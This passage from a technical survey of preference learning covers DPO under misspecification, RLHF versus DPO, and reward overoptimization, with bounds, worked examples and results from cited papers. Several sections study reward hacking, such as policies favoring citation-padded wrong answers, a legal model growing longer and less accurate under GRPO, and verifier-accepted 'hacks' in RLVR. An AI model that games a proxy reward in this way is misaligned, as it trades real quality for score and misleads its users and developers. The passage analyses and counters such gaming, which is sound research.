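ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and s is the slope of the link function at zero. The quantity ε_D is the smallest difference in value that comparisons of batches of size D can reliably detect, and it shrinks at least as fast as H/√D.

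This guarantee is much weaker than a PAC guarantee. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy bring little improvement, but a completely different policy might still be far better. The guarantee also requires a great deal of data. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many comparisons per update. For a policy with only 5,000 parameters, that term stays above 1 until each update uses about 25 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

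In experiments, Zhang and Ying used just one comparison of two trajectories per update. They trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, on artificial preferences that followed either a logistic or a linear link function. The other methods always assumed a logistic one. The table gives the average final return:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
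|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

The most informative comparison is with ZPG, an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Ying that also tries random changes to the policy but uses the logistic function to estimate how much better the changed policy is. With the wrong link function, ZPG usually still moves the policy in the right direction, but by the wrong distance. ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its assumption was correct, but when the assumption was wrong, it lost 388 points on HalfCheetah, while Sign-SZPO lost 47. On Hopper, the two methods' confidence intervals overlap slightly under the linear link. The reward-model method did badly even with the correct link function, so its low scores are weak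 evidence about the effect of misspecification.

One comparison per update was enough here partly because the robots' movements are mostly deterministic, so a single trajectory represents a policy well. If outcomes were as random as those of the risky action, the same procedure would tend to move toward the worse policy.

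## Direct preference optimization with a policy class too small for the reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy directly on comparisons, assuming they follow the Bradley–Terry model. It is easier to run than two-stage RLHF, partly because it does not sample from the policy during training. But DPO matches each policy to a particular reward, so a limited policy class also limits the rewards it can learn. Even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO can return a worse policy than the one it started from.

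### The reward implied by a policy

If any policy is allowed, the one that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty has a simple formula:

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) × exp(r(x, a)/τ) / Z(x),

where τ is the weight of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = τ ln(π*(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + τ ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two of them. DPO therefore assigns each candidate policy π the implicit reward

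r_π(x, a) = τ ln(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x))

and minimizes the average of −ln σ(r_π(x, winner) − r_π(x, loser)). This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy's implicit reward in place of a separate one.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, τ is 0.5, and people choose the better response 73% of the time. The two-stage method infers a reward gap of 1, then makes the better response e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 88%. DPO reaches the same policy in one step, because the reward gap implied by that policy, 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.12), is also about 1.

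This equivalence needs a strong form of realizability. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that the policy class contains the formula's optimum for every bounded reward, and note that even deriving DPO's loss requires this. Under this assumption, with n comparisons, the shortfall in DPO's penalized value is at most of order

√(C R² e^(4R) ln(|Π|/δ) / n),

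where R is the highest possible reward and C is the largest coverage coefficient in the policy class Π. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies the required data by about 27,000. The exponential term affects all known methods that use only comparisons, and Viano and colleagues show that accurate ratings of how much better the winner is can remove it.

The formula still holds when the reference policy strongly favors worse responses, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also fails in that case. If the reference policy gives the better response 1% of the time, and the reward gap and τ each equal 1, both methods raise that probability to only 2.7%, which may be undesirable but is the optimum of their shared objective.

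### A projection weighted by comparison counts

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of all possible rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does when the true reward lies outside that part. With expected label frequencies in place of random labels, it picks the policy that minimizes

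the sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × KL(true choice probabilities ‖ implied choice probabilities).

They call this a projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policies can express. If the true reward is among them, every term can be zero, and the counts don't matter as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. If the true reward is not among them, the policy has to get some pairs wrong, and the counts determine which ones.

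Their example has one prompt and three responses: a fair one worth 1, a good one worth 2 and a bad one worth 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, for an average reward of 1. The policy class has a single parameter θ, and gives the fair, good and bad responses probabilities proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

A positive θ shifts probability from the good response to the fair one, and a negative θ does the opposite. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are τθ for the fair response, −τθ for the good one and 0 for the bad one. With τ = 1, placing the fair response 1 above the bad one requires θ = 1, but placing the good response 2 above the bad one requires θ = −2, so no single θ fits both.

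The table shows where DPO converges for τ = 1 when people compare good with fair five times, good with bad five times, and fair with bad a varying number of times.

| Comparisons of fair with bad | θ | Probability of fair, good, bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 10 | −0.22 | 26%, 41%, 33% | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 35%, 32%, 33% | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
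| 500 | 0.91 | 64%, 10%, 26% | 0.85 |

People prefer the fair response to the bad one 73% of the time, and this policy class can reflect that only by raising θ, which makes the good response less likely. With enough such comparisons, the gain in fit outweighs the errors on the few pairs that include the good response.

We can calculate the tipping point from the slope of the loss at θ = 0, where the policy implies that every choice is a coin flip. Each comparison of fair with bad pushes θ up in proportion to 0.731 − 0.5. Each comparison of good with bad pushes it down in proportion to 0.881 − 0.5, and each comparison of good with fair pushes it down in proportion to 2 × (0.731 − 0.5), because θ moves those two responses in opposite directions. DPO therefore prefers fair to good whenever

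comparisons of fair with bad > 2 × (good with fair) + 1.65 × (good with bad).

With five of each on the right, this happens once there are at least 19 comparisons of fair with bad. The average reward falls below the reference policy's at the same point, because it is below 1 exactly when θ is positive. The threshold is the same for every τ.

More data in the same proportions would not help, since multiplying all the counts in the row with 50 by a million leaves θ at 0.40. Poor coverage is not the cause either, because the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and no coverage coefficient exceeds 3. The policy class also contains policies with an average reward close to 2, at very negative values of θ.

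Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model can give each response its own score. It then learns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 whatever the proportions, and the best penalized policy in the class has θ ≈ −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42.

A developer could easily miss the reversal. With 50 comparisons of fair with bad, even the true reward agrees with only 74% of the labels, because the choices are noisy, and DPO's implicit reward agrees with about 64%. The error is much clearer in the comparisons of good with fair, where DPO implies that people choose fair 69% of the time, when they actually choose it only 27% of the time.

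### Letting the fitted reward differ from the implicit one

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to DPO's implicit reward. These variables can change the fitted reward only in ways that would not change the policy RLHF produces.

Their analysis assumes a large τ, so that the policy stays close to the reference policy. RLHF's choice then depends only on how much a small change in each parameter would raise the average reward. In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between good and fair, so only the difference between their rewards matters, and the best θ is approximately

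(reward of fair − reward of good) / (2τ).

Adding the same amount c to both rewards does not affect this, so AuxDPO can fit the rewards τθ + c, −τθ + c and 0 to the comparisons. With τ = 1, the values θ = −0.5 and c = 1.5 give exactly 1, 2 and 0. Every implied choice probability is then correct, so the counts no longer matter. The resulting policy gives the good response 51% of the time and has an average reward of 1.20.

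Gopalan and colleagues also tried two DPO variants on the data with 50 comparisons of fair with bad. IPO uses a squared loss, and DPOP adds a penalty that encourages a high probability for the preferred response. Both still favored fair over good, with an average reward of 0.97.

AuxDPO matches RLHF only if τ is large enough. At τ = 1, it gives θ = −0.5, half the exact optimum of −1.0. At τ = 10, it gives θ = −0.050, close to the optimum of −0.053, but the policy barely changes and the average reward rises only to about 1.02.

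For a language model, AuxDPO adds one auxiliary number for each response in the dataset. The theory requires these numbers, multiplied by the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, to average to zero. When a model has billions of parameters and the dataset has far fewer responses, the gradients will usually be linearly independent, so the condition holds exactly on the sample only if every auxiliary number is zero. The implementation instead penalizes violations within each batch and keeps the auxiliary numbers away from zero. The theorem therefore only loosely describes how AuxDPO behaves in large models.

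Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models and two benchmarks. RewardBench v2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, whose correct and incorrect answers they turned into preference pairs. For the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and evaluated on the rest. For the out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset. They measured accuracy as how often a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, for DPO and then AuxDPO.

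| Model | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | MMLU-Pro, out-of-domain | RewardBench, in-domain | RewardBench, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 / 63 | 8 / 14 | 56 / 67 | 14 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 / 46 | 6 / 13 | 77 / 86 | 14 / 43 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53 / 62 | 11 / 22 | 55 / 65 | −8 / 18 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, although IPO beat both on the out-of-domain MMLU-Pro test with Llama 3.2 1B. AuxDPO also beat DPO when Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro. The base model answered 25% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO reduced accuracy from 27% to 24%, while AuxDPO raised it to 35%.

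These results show that AuxDPO is useful, but not that it works by correcting misspecification. Better evidence for that comes from tests in which the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small set of added parameters. A limited policy class should cause the most trouble in these tests, and AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in them. However, AuxDPO also used more memory, reserving 81 GiB on most of the eight GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

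### Which class is misspecified

The three-response example limits the policy class but not the reward class, which favors two-stage RLHF. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the methods under every combination of limited and unlimited policy and reward classes. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

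| | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Policy class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods are optimal | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Reward class does not** | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

Their example where RLHF does better uses essentially the same one-parameter policy class, but now the fair response is as good as the good one, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. If people compare all pairs equally often, raising θ improves the fit for one of the two equally good responses and worsens it for the other. DPO therefore stays at θ = 0 and gives the bad response a third of the time. RLHF learns the rewards correctly and, at τ = 0.1, gives the bad response less than 0.01% of the time by strongly favoring one of the other two.

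Swapping the restrictions reverses the result. If the policy class contains every policy but the reward model must score the bad response exactly halfway between the other two, the best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO finds the optimal policy and almost never gives the bad response.

When both classes are misspecified, the comparison between RLHF and DPO depends on which learns the better reward. If the reward class consists of exactly the rewards that the policies imply, RLHF and DPO return the same policy. In the example with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a reward model restricted to scores of the form α, −α and 0 would learn α = 0.40 from the data with 50 comparisons of fair with bad, and RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO.

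Online DPO can do better than both methods in this matched case because it collects new comparisons of responses from the current policy. But it can't always compensate for a limited policy class. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which the reward class is correct and online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

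In practice, reward models are sometimes much smaller than policies. Shi and colleagues cite a 6-billion-parameter reward model used with a 175-billion-parameter policy. This difference in size does not by itself favor DPO, because the policy has a harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token, and the right probability for an early token depends on what the reference policy would write next. Suppose an opening word can lead to an ending worth 2 or an ending worth 0, and τ is 1. If the reference policy would choose the better ending 10% of the time, the word's effective value is ln(0.1e² + 0.9), or 0.49. At 90%, the value is 1.91, although the rewards are the same.

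Shi and colleagues checked the predictions with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks, and to weaken the learned reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak and also when both were weak, and Shi and colleagues attribute the latter result to an especially weak reward model. In the strong-reward condition, RLHF used the true reward and so had no estimation error, which favors RLHF and gives little evidence about reward models learned from real comparisons.

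Larger studies they cite show a similar pattern. RLHF beat DPO on safety and programming benchmarks when it had a perfect reward signal, while DPO beat RLHF in the original DPO tests, where the reward model was relatively weak.

### What limited data adds

RLHF can also have an advantage when both classes are correct, because a reward may have a simple structure that the optimal policy lacks. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. But the optimal policy for that token also depends on what is likely to follow, so it can depend on all d.

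They measure the average squared error in the reward differences between compared responses. With n comparisons, a reward model that searches for the best set of k features has an error of at most order

k ln d / n,

while no way of estimating DPO's implicit reward can get below order d/n, provided n is at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors. For d = 8,192 and k = 10, the ratio of the two is about 90.

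The practical advantage is probably smaller. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features matter in one reward model. For d = 8,192, this reduces the ratio to between 1.5 and 2.6, ignoring constants. The condition on n also requires about 67 million comparisons. Searching through all sets of k features is usually impractical, and a faster method has an error bound of order √(k ln d / n), which is no better than DPO's upper bound once n reaches d².

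They trained GPT-2 Large with both methods on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, for helpfulness and for safety. Learning a separate reward still did better than direct preference optimization as the number of comparisons fell. But if rewards and policies depend linearly on the same features of whole responses, both methods have to learn the same parameters and need the same amount of data.

### When DPO remains the better choice

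DPO is clearly more accurate than two-stage RLHF when the policy class contains the penalized optimum and the reward class does not contain the true reward. This is most plausible when the developer can train the whole policy but only a small reward model, or one with most of its layers frozen. DPO is also preferable when the two methods would learn equally good rewards, because it needs less compute and is simpler to train. Two-stage RLHF is the safer choice if only a small part of the policy is trainable and an accurate reward model is available.

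A developer who uses DPO can reduce the risk of a reversal by choosing which pairs people compare. In the three-response example, comparing all pairs equally often avoids the reversal, and comparing only good with fair would give θ = −0.5, as AuxDPO does. With a real model, nobody knows in advance which comparisons are informative, but the developer can check the implied choice probabilities separately for each type of pair to see where the policy fits badly and where to collect more labels.

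## What happens when a policy is optimized against the learned reward

Two-stage RLHF and DPO both end up optimizing a policy against a learned reward. Even if that reward is accurate for typical responses, optimizing against it can produce a poor policy, because optimization favors responses whose scores are too high. The resulting loss of true reward is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

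*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with one prompt and three responses. The learned score is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious feature. The responses could be, for instance, an accurate answer, a vague answer and a wrong answer padded with citations. The spurious feature would then be citations, which only the padded answer has.

| | Accurate | Vague | Padded |
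|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Learned score | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The score has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward over the reference policy's responses, so it would pass most checks. But the padded answer has the highest score, so a policy that fully optimizes the score always gives that answer.

Best-of-N sampling shows the effect of partial optimization. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimization. A single draw earns 0.743 on average. At N = 4 the average rises to 0.844, because four draws usually include an accurate answer and rarely a padded one. From N = 19 on, best-of-N does worse than a single draw. At N = 100 it earns only 0.47, because 87% of sets of 100 draws include a padded answer.

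Optimizing an imperfect score does not always reduce response quality. If a reward model overrates every response by the same amount, best-of-N still picks the best response, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The effect depends on whether the errors favor the responses that optimization selects.

### The regret of best-of-N sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much regret this can cause. Let γ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses to a prompt, and let C be the coverage coefficient of the policy that best-of-N is competing with. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, the regret is at most of order

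C ln(1/γ)/N + γ√N.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The size of the second term follows from the link between coverage and regret in the misspecified case. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as the reference policy does, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and its average overestimate is at most γ√N.

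With γ = 0.05 and N = 100, the second term is 0.5, up to constants and logarithms, which is half the reward range and ten times the typical error. Regret can get this large if the reward model concentrates its errors on a few responses. Suppose 1% of responses are worth 0.01 but score 0.51, while the rest are worth 0.5 and score 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, so γ is 0.05. A single draw has a regret of 0.005, but best-of-100 returns an overrated response 63% of the time and has a regret of 0.31. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that regret of order γ√N is unavoidable for best-of-N in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

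Choosing N well only partly solves the problem. The best N gives a regret bound of order (Cγ²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms, while the general lower bound for any method is of order γ√C. For γ = 0.05 and C = 16, ignoring constants as well, the best N is about 47, the regret bound is 0.34, and the lower bound is 0.2. Best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound if the policy it competes with never makes any response more than about C times as likely as the reference policy does. A policy that always gives the same response meets this condition. But a developer seldom knows the right N, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

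### Measurements of overoptimization

The standard measurement is from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a "gold" reward model as the true reward and optimized policies against proxy reward models. The gold score was a predictable function of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-N to improve the gold score, and also to damage it. Larger policies started out better and gained less than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence.

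For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

gold score = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL,

and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Penalizing long answers did not prevent the decline.

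Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extended the formula to include the amount of preference data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The extended formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance in performance, both for best-of-N and policies of the KL-penalized form.

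*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that overoptimization also occurs when the reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, instead of a reward model that learns from comparisons. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% at about step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

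The decline can also be much steeper. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On 320 held-out examples, training turned 141 correct answers wrong and only 4 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller test set of 84 examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007.

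### KL regularization and its limits

The KL penalty is the usual defense. In the example with the padded answer, the best penalty weight is τ = 0.09, which gives an average true reward of 0.82. At τ = 0.02, the policy gives the padded answer 86% of the time, and its average true reward falls to 0.47. A weak penalty therefore allows the same decline as a large N. Similarly, in experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score.

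One reason is that KL divergence grows slowly as a policy concentrates on rare responses. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 from the reference policy and a coverage coefficient of about 50. For best-of-10,000, the divergence is only 8.2, but the coefficient is about 5,000.

We can see more exactly what a KL penalty protects against from an inequality that holds for any policy:

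average overestimate ≤ τ × KL + τ ln(average of e^(error/τ) under the reference policy).

The penalty subtracts the first term on the right, so the penalized score is a cautious estimate of the policy's value as long as the second term is small. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the second term is γ²/(2τ), which is 0.06 for γ = 0.05 and τ = 0.02. If the same γ comes from overrating 1% of responses by 0.5, the second term is 0.41. A small mean squared error therefore isn't enough to make a KL penalty safe. Huang, Block and colleagues note that for some problems no choice of τ achieves a regret of order γ√C.

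With normal errors, the penalty works much better. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) add random noise to the scores before best-of-N selects a response, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. As N grows, this approaches the KL-penalized optimum with τ equal to the scale of the noise. They prove that if the errors are normal and τ = γ/√C, the regret is at most about 3γ√C for large N, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

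The required N can be very large, however, because it grows exponentially with the reward range divided by τ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with γ = 0.35 and C = 2, N is about 230 for rewards between 0 and 1 and about 2.4 billion for rewards between 0 and 5. The right τ also depends on C, which the developer doesn't know.

### Penalizing the coverage coefficient

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence of a policy π from the reference policy equals (C(π) − 1)/2, where C(π) is the policy's coverage coefficient. A χ² penalty is therefore a direct penalty on poor coverage. The argument for it takes three steps:

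1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learned reward overestimates the value of π by at most γ√C(π).
2. For any penalty weight β > 0, γ√C(π) ≤ βC(π)/2 + γ²/(2β). The penalized score therefore never exceeds the true value by more than a constant that is the same for every policy.
3. Let π* be any policy we want to compete with, and let C* be its coverage coefficient. The policy with the highest penalized score scores at least as high as π*, so its regret relative to π* is at most γ√C* + βC*/2 + γ²/(2β).

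With β = γ/√C*, the bound is 2γ√C*. For γ = 0.05 and C* = 16, that is 0.4, and a β that is wrong by a factor of two raises it only to 0.45. The errors can have any distribution, and the data need to cover only π*, a condition called single-policy coverage. Unpenalized optimization generally requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover every candidate policy well.

In the example with the padded answer, the χ² optimum multiplies each reference probability by

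max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.094, λ is 0.36. The vague answer gets probability 0, the accurate one 94% and the padded one 6%, for an average true reward of 0.87. The best KL penalty achieves only 0.82, because it multiplies probabilities by an exponential function of the score. A τ small enough to eliminate the vague answer would make the padded one very common. The χ² multiplier grows only linearly, so the padded answer's slightly higher score gives it little advantage. But the penalty still has to be large enough. If β is below 0.002, this policy always gives the padded answer too.

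Huang, Block and colleagues apply the χ² penalty at the time of use, without retraining the model. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw N responses and choose λ so that the multipliers average 1 over the sample.
2. Draw new responses one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one last draw if it accepts none of N.

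In the example, this accepts an accurate answer 28% of the time, a padded one 44% of the time and a vague one never. Most accepted answers are still accurate, because accurate answers are about 25 times as common as padded ones. The regret bound is of order γ√C* if N is at least of order √C*/γ, which is about 80 for γ = 0.05 and C* = 16. For a fixed β, drawing more responses does not weaken the guarantee. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and levelled off.

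For training, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive a version of DPO called χPO, first released in 2024. It adds the probability ratio π/π_ref to the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward:

implicit reward = τ(ln(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref).

Making a response 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy requires raising its implicit reward by 4.6τ in DPO and by 103.6τ in χPO. Under χPO, the policy therefore needs much stronger evidence to favor rare responses. If people's choices follow Bradley–Terry, the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on the coverage of the policy it is compared against, rather than the worst coverage in the policy class. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also show that no algorithm can have this guarantee for general preferences, which can be cyclic.

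### Training against a pessimistic reward

Another approach is to make the learned reward itself pessimistic. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model. The adversary picks the reward that minimizes

prediction loss on the comparisons + a weight × the policy's average reward.

The adversary can lower a response's score with little loss of fit if the data contain little information about that response, but lowering a well-tested score makes the fit worse. This is a softer version of the maximin criterion, in which the adversary is penalized for choosing rewards that fit the data badly instead of being forbidden to choose them.

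The guarantee requires Bradley–Terry choices and a reward class that contains the true reward. With n comparisons, the policy's shortfall against any comparison policy is at most on the order of C²√(complexity of the reward class/n), where C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. Doubling C requires 16 times as many comparisons for the same bound. When data are limited, the method needs good coverage of only the comparison policy, but it does not handle misspecification.

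Liu, Lu and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, the problem reduces to adding to DPO an imitation loss that rewards the policy for giving the preferred responses in the data. They call this regularized preference optimization (RPO). Their example has three responses a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which someone preferred a to b. DPO reduces the probability of b to 0 but doesn't determine how to divide the probability between a and c. A DPO policy may therefore give c half the time and average a reward of 0.5, less than the reference policy's 0.675, while an RPO policy always gives a.

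RPO relies heavily on the label here. Under Bradley–Terry, a person would prefer b 38% of the time, and with that label RPO would always give b. The guarantee may also fail for real language models. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that DPO with an imitation loss can lose single-policy coverage when the policy class is not convex, and the policies a neural network can represent do not form a convex class.

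Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep a separate reward model and fine-tune it against best-of-N. Their method, PET, lowers the score advantage of best-of-N over a reference policy while keeping the reward model's predictions accurate on the comparisons. In the padded-answer example, lowering that answer's score would remove much of the advantage while barely worsening the fit, since only 4% of random pairs include it. Under assumptions similar to those of Liu, Lu and colleagues, the resulting policy is guaranteed to do about as well as best-of-N with any other reward, provided that the data cover the policy produced by that reward.

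On TL;DR, a summarization dataset, PET raised the win rate of best-of-N against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference policy but still performed about as well as or better than DPO, RPO and χPO, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

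A χ² penalty depends on how the policy's overall distribution differs from the reference policy's. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative, because it also holds back unusual responses that the reward model scores correctly. In April 2026 they proposed estimating the uncertainty of each response separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The prediction error tends to be larger for unfamiliar responses, so best-of-N selects the response with the highest

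learned score − λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a harder set of math problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
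|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Learned score and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the learned score and picking the most familiar response worked best, so the gains there are evidence both that the penalty works and that the reward model was poor on those problems. The choice of features also mattered. When the network predicted the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% at the best penalty strength in that test. When it predicted a random network's features instead, accuracy was at most 74.9%.

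This method assumes that the reward model is reliable on familiar responses and that good responses are familiar enough to avoid a large penalty. It does not protect against a common mistake that the reward model overrates. Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee only for a simplified setting with linear rewards. In that setting, the method's advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(ln N), and its shortfall from the best sampled response becomes negligible relative to that response's reward.

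### A KL-regularized bound with a misspecification term

Pessimism makes sense when the dataset is fixed. A learner that can collect new ratings can afford to be optimistic, because it will discover its mistakes when it tries the responses it overrates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, analyze such a learner. In each of T rounds, it fits a reward to past ratings, adds a bonus for uncertain responses and samples from the KL-penalized optimum for the result. In June 2026 they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its total regret is at most of order

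(1/τ) × [d ln(|F|T/δ) + Tζ²].

Here F is the finite class of candidate rewards. The quantity d is a version of the eluder dimension, and it measures how often a response's reward can still be uncertain after earlier ratings. The misspecification level ζ is the largest error that the best candidate makes on any response. The bound needs no coverage coefficient because the learner collects its own data instead of using a fixed dataset.

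If d grows slowly with T, the first term contributes less and less per round. The second term adds ζ²/τ to every round, however long learning continues. For ζ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this addition is 0.025, ignoring constants. In tasks with H successive decisions, the corresponding term also grows as H³.

The apparently favorable dependence on ζ² instead of ζ comes partly from measuring regret on the KL-penalized objective. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the learned reward is 0.05 too high for one and 0.05 too low for the other. At τ = 0.1, the optimized policy gives the first response 73% of the time. Its average true reward doesn't change, and its penalized value falls by only 0.011, which is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Reducing τ brings the penalized objective closer to the true reward, but the misspecification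 term grows in proportion to 1/τ.

The bound also requires the best candidate to be accurate on every response. A candidate that overrates 1% of responses by 0.5 has a root-mean-square error of only 0.05, but its ζ is 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the misspecification term is then 2.5 per round, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues list heavy-tailed errors as an open problem for their analysis. Their algorithm also requires ζ as an input, though they suggest running several copies with different guesses for ζ and selecting among them.

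### Auditing a flawed verifier

None of these penalties identifies which high-scoring responses are wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic verifier, such as a set of software tests, replaces the reward model. They assume the verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

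Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B, but only one is correct and the other is a hack. The training data look the same either way, because the verifier gives both a reward of 1. An update that makes B less common removes hacks if A is correct, but removes correct responses if B is correct. Moya and colleagues therefore prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. This includes regularization, which uses only the policy and the verifier.

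Whether hacks take over depends partly on how common they are at the start. In a simulation where the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of those accepted responses were hacks, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

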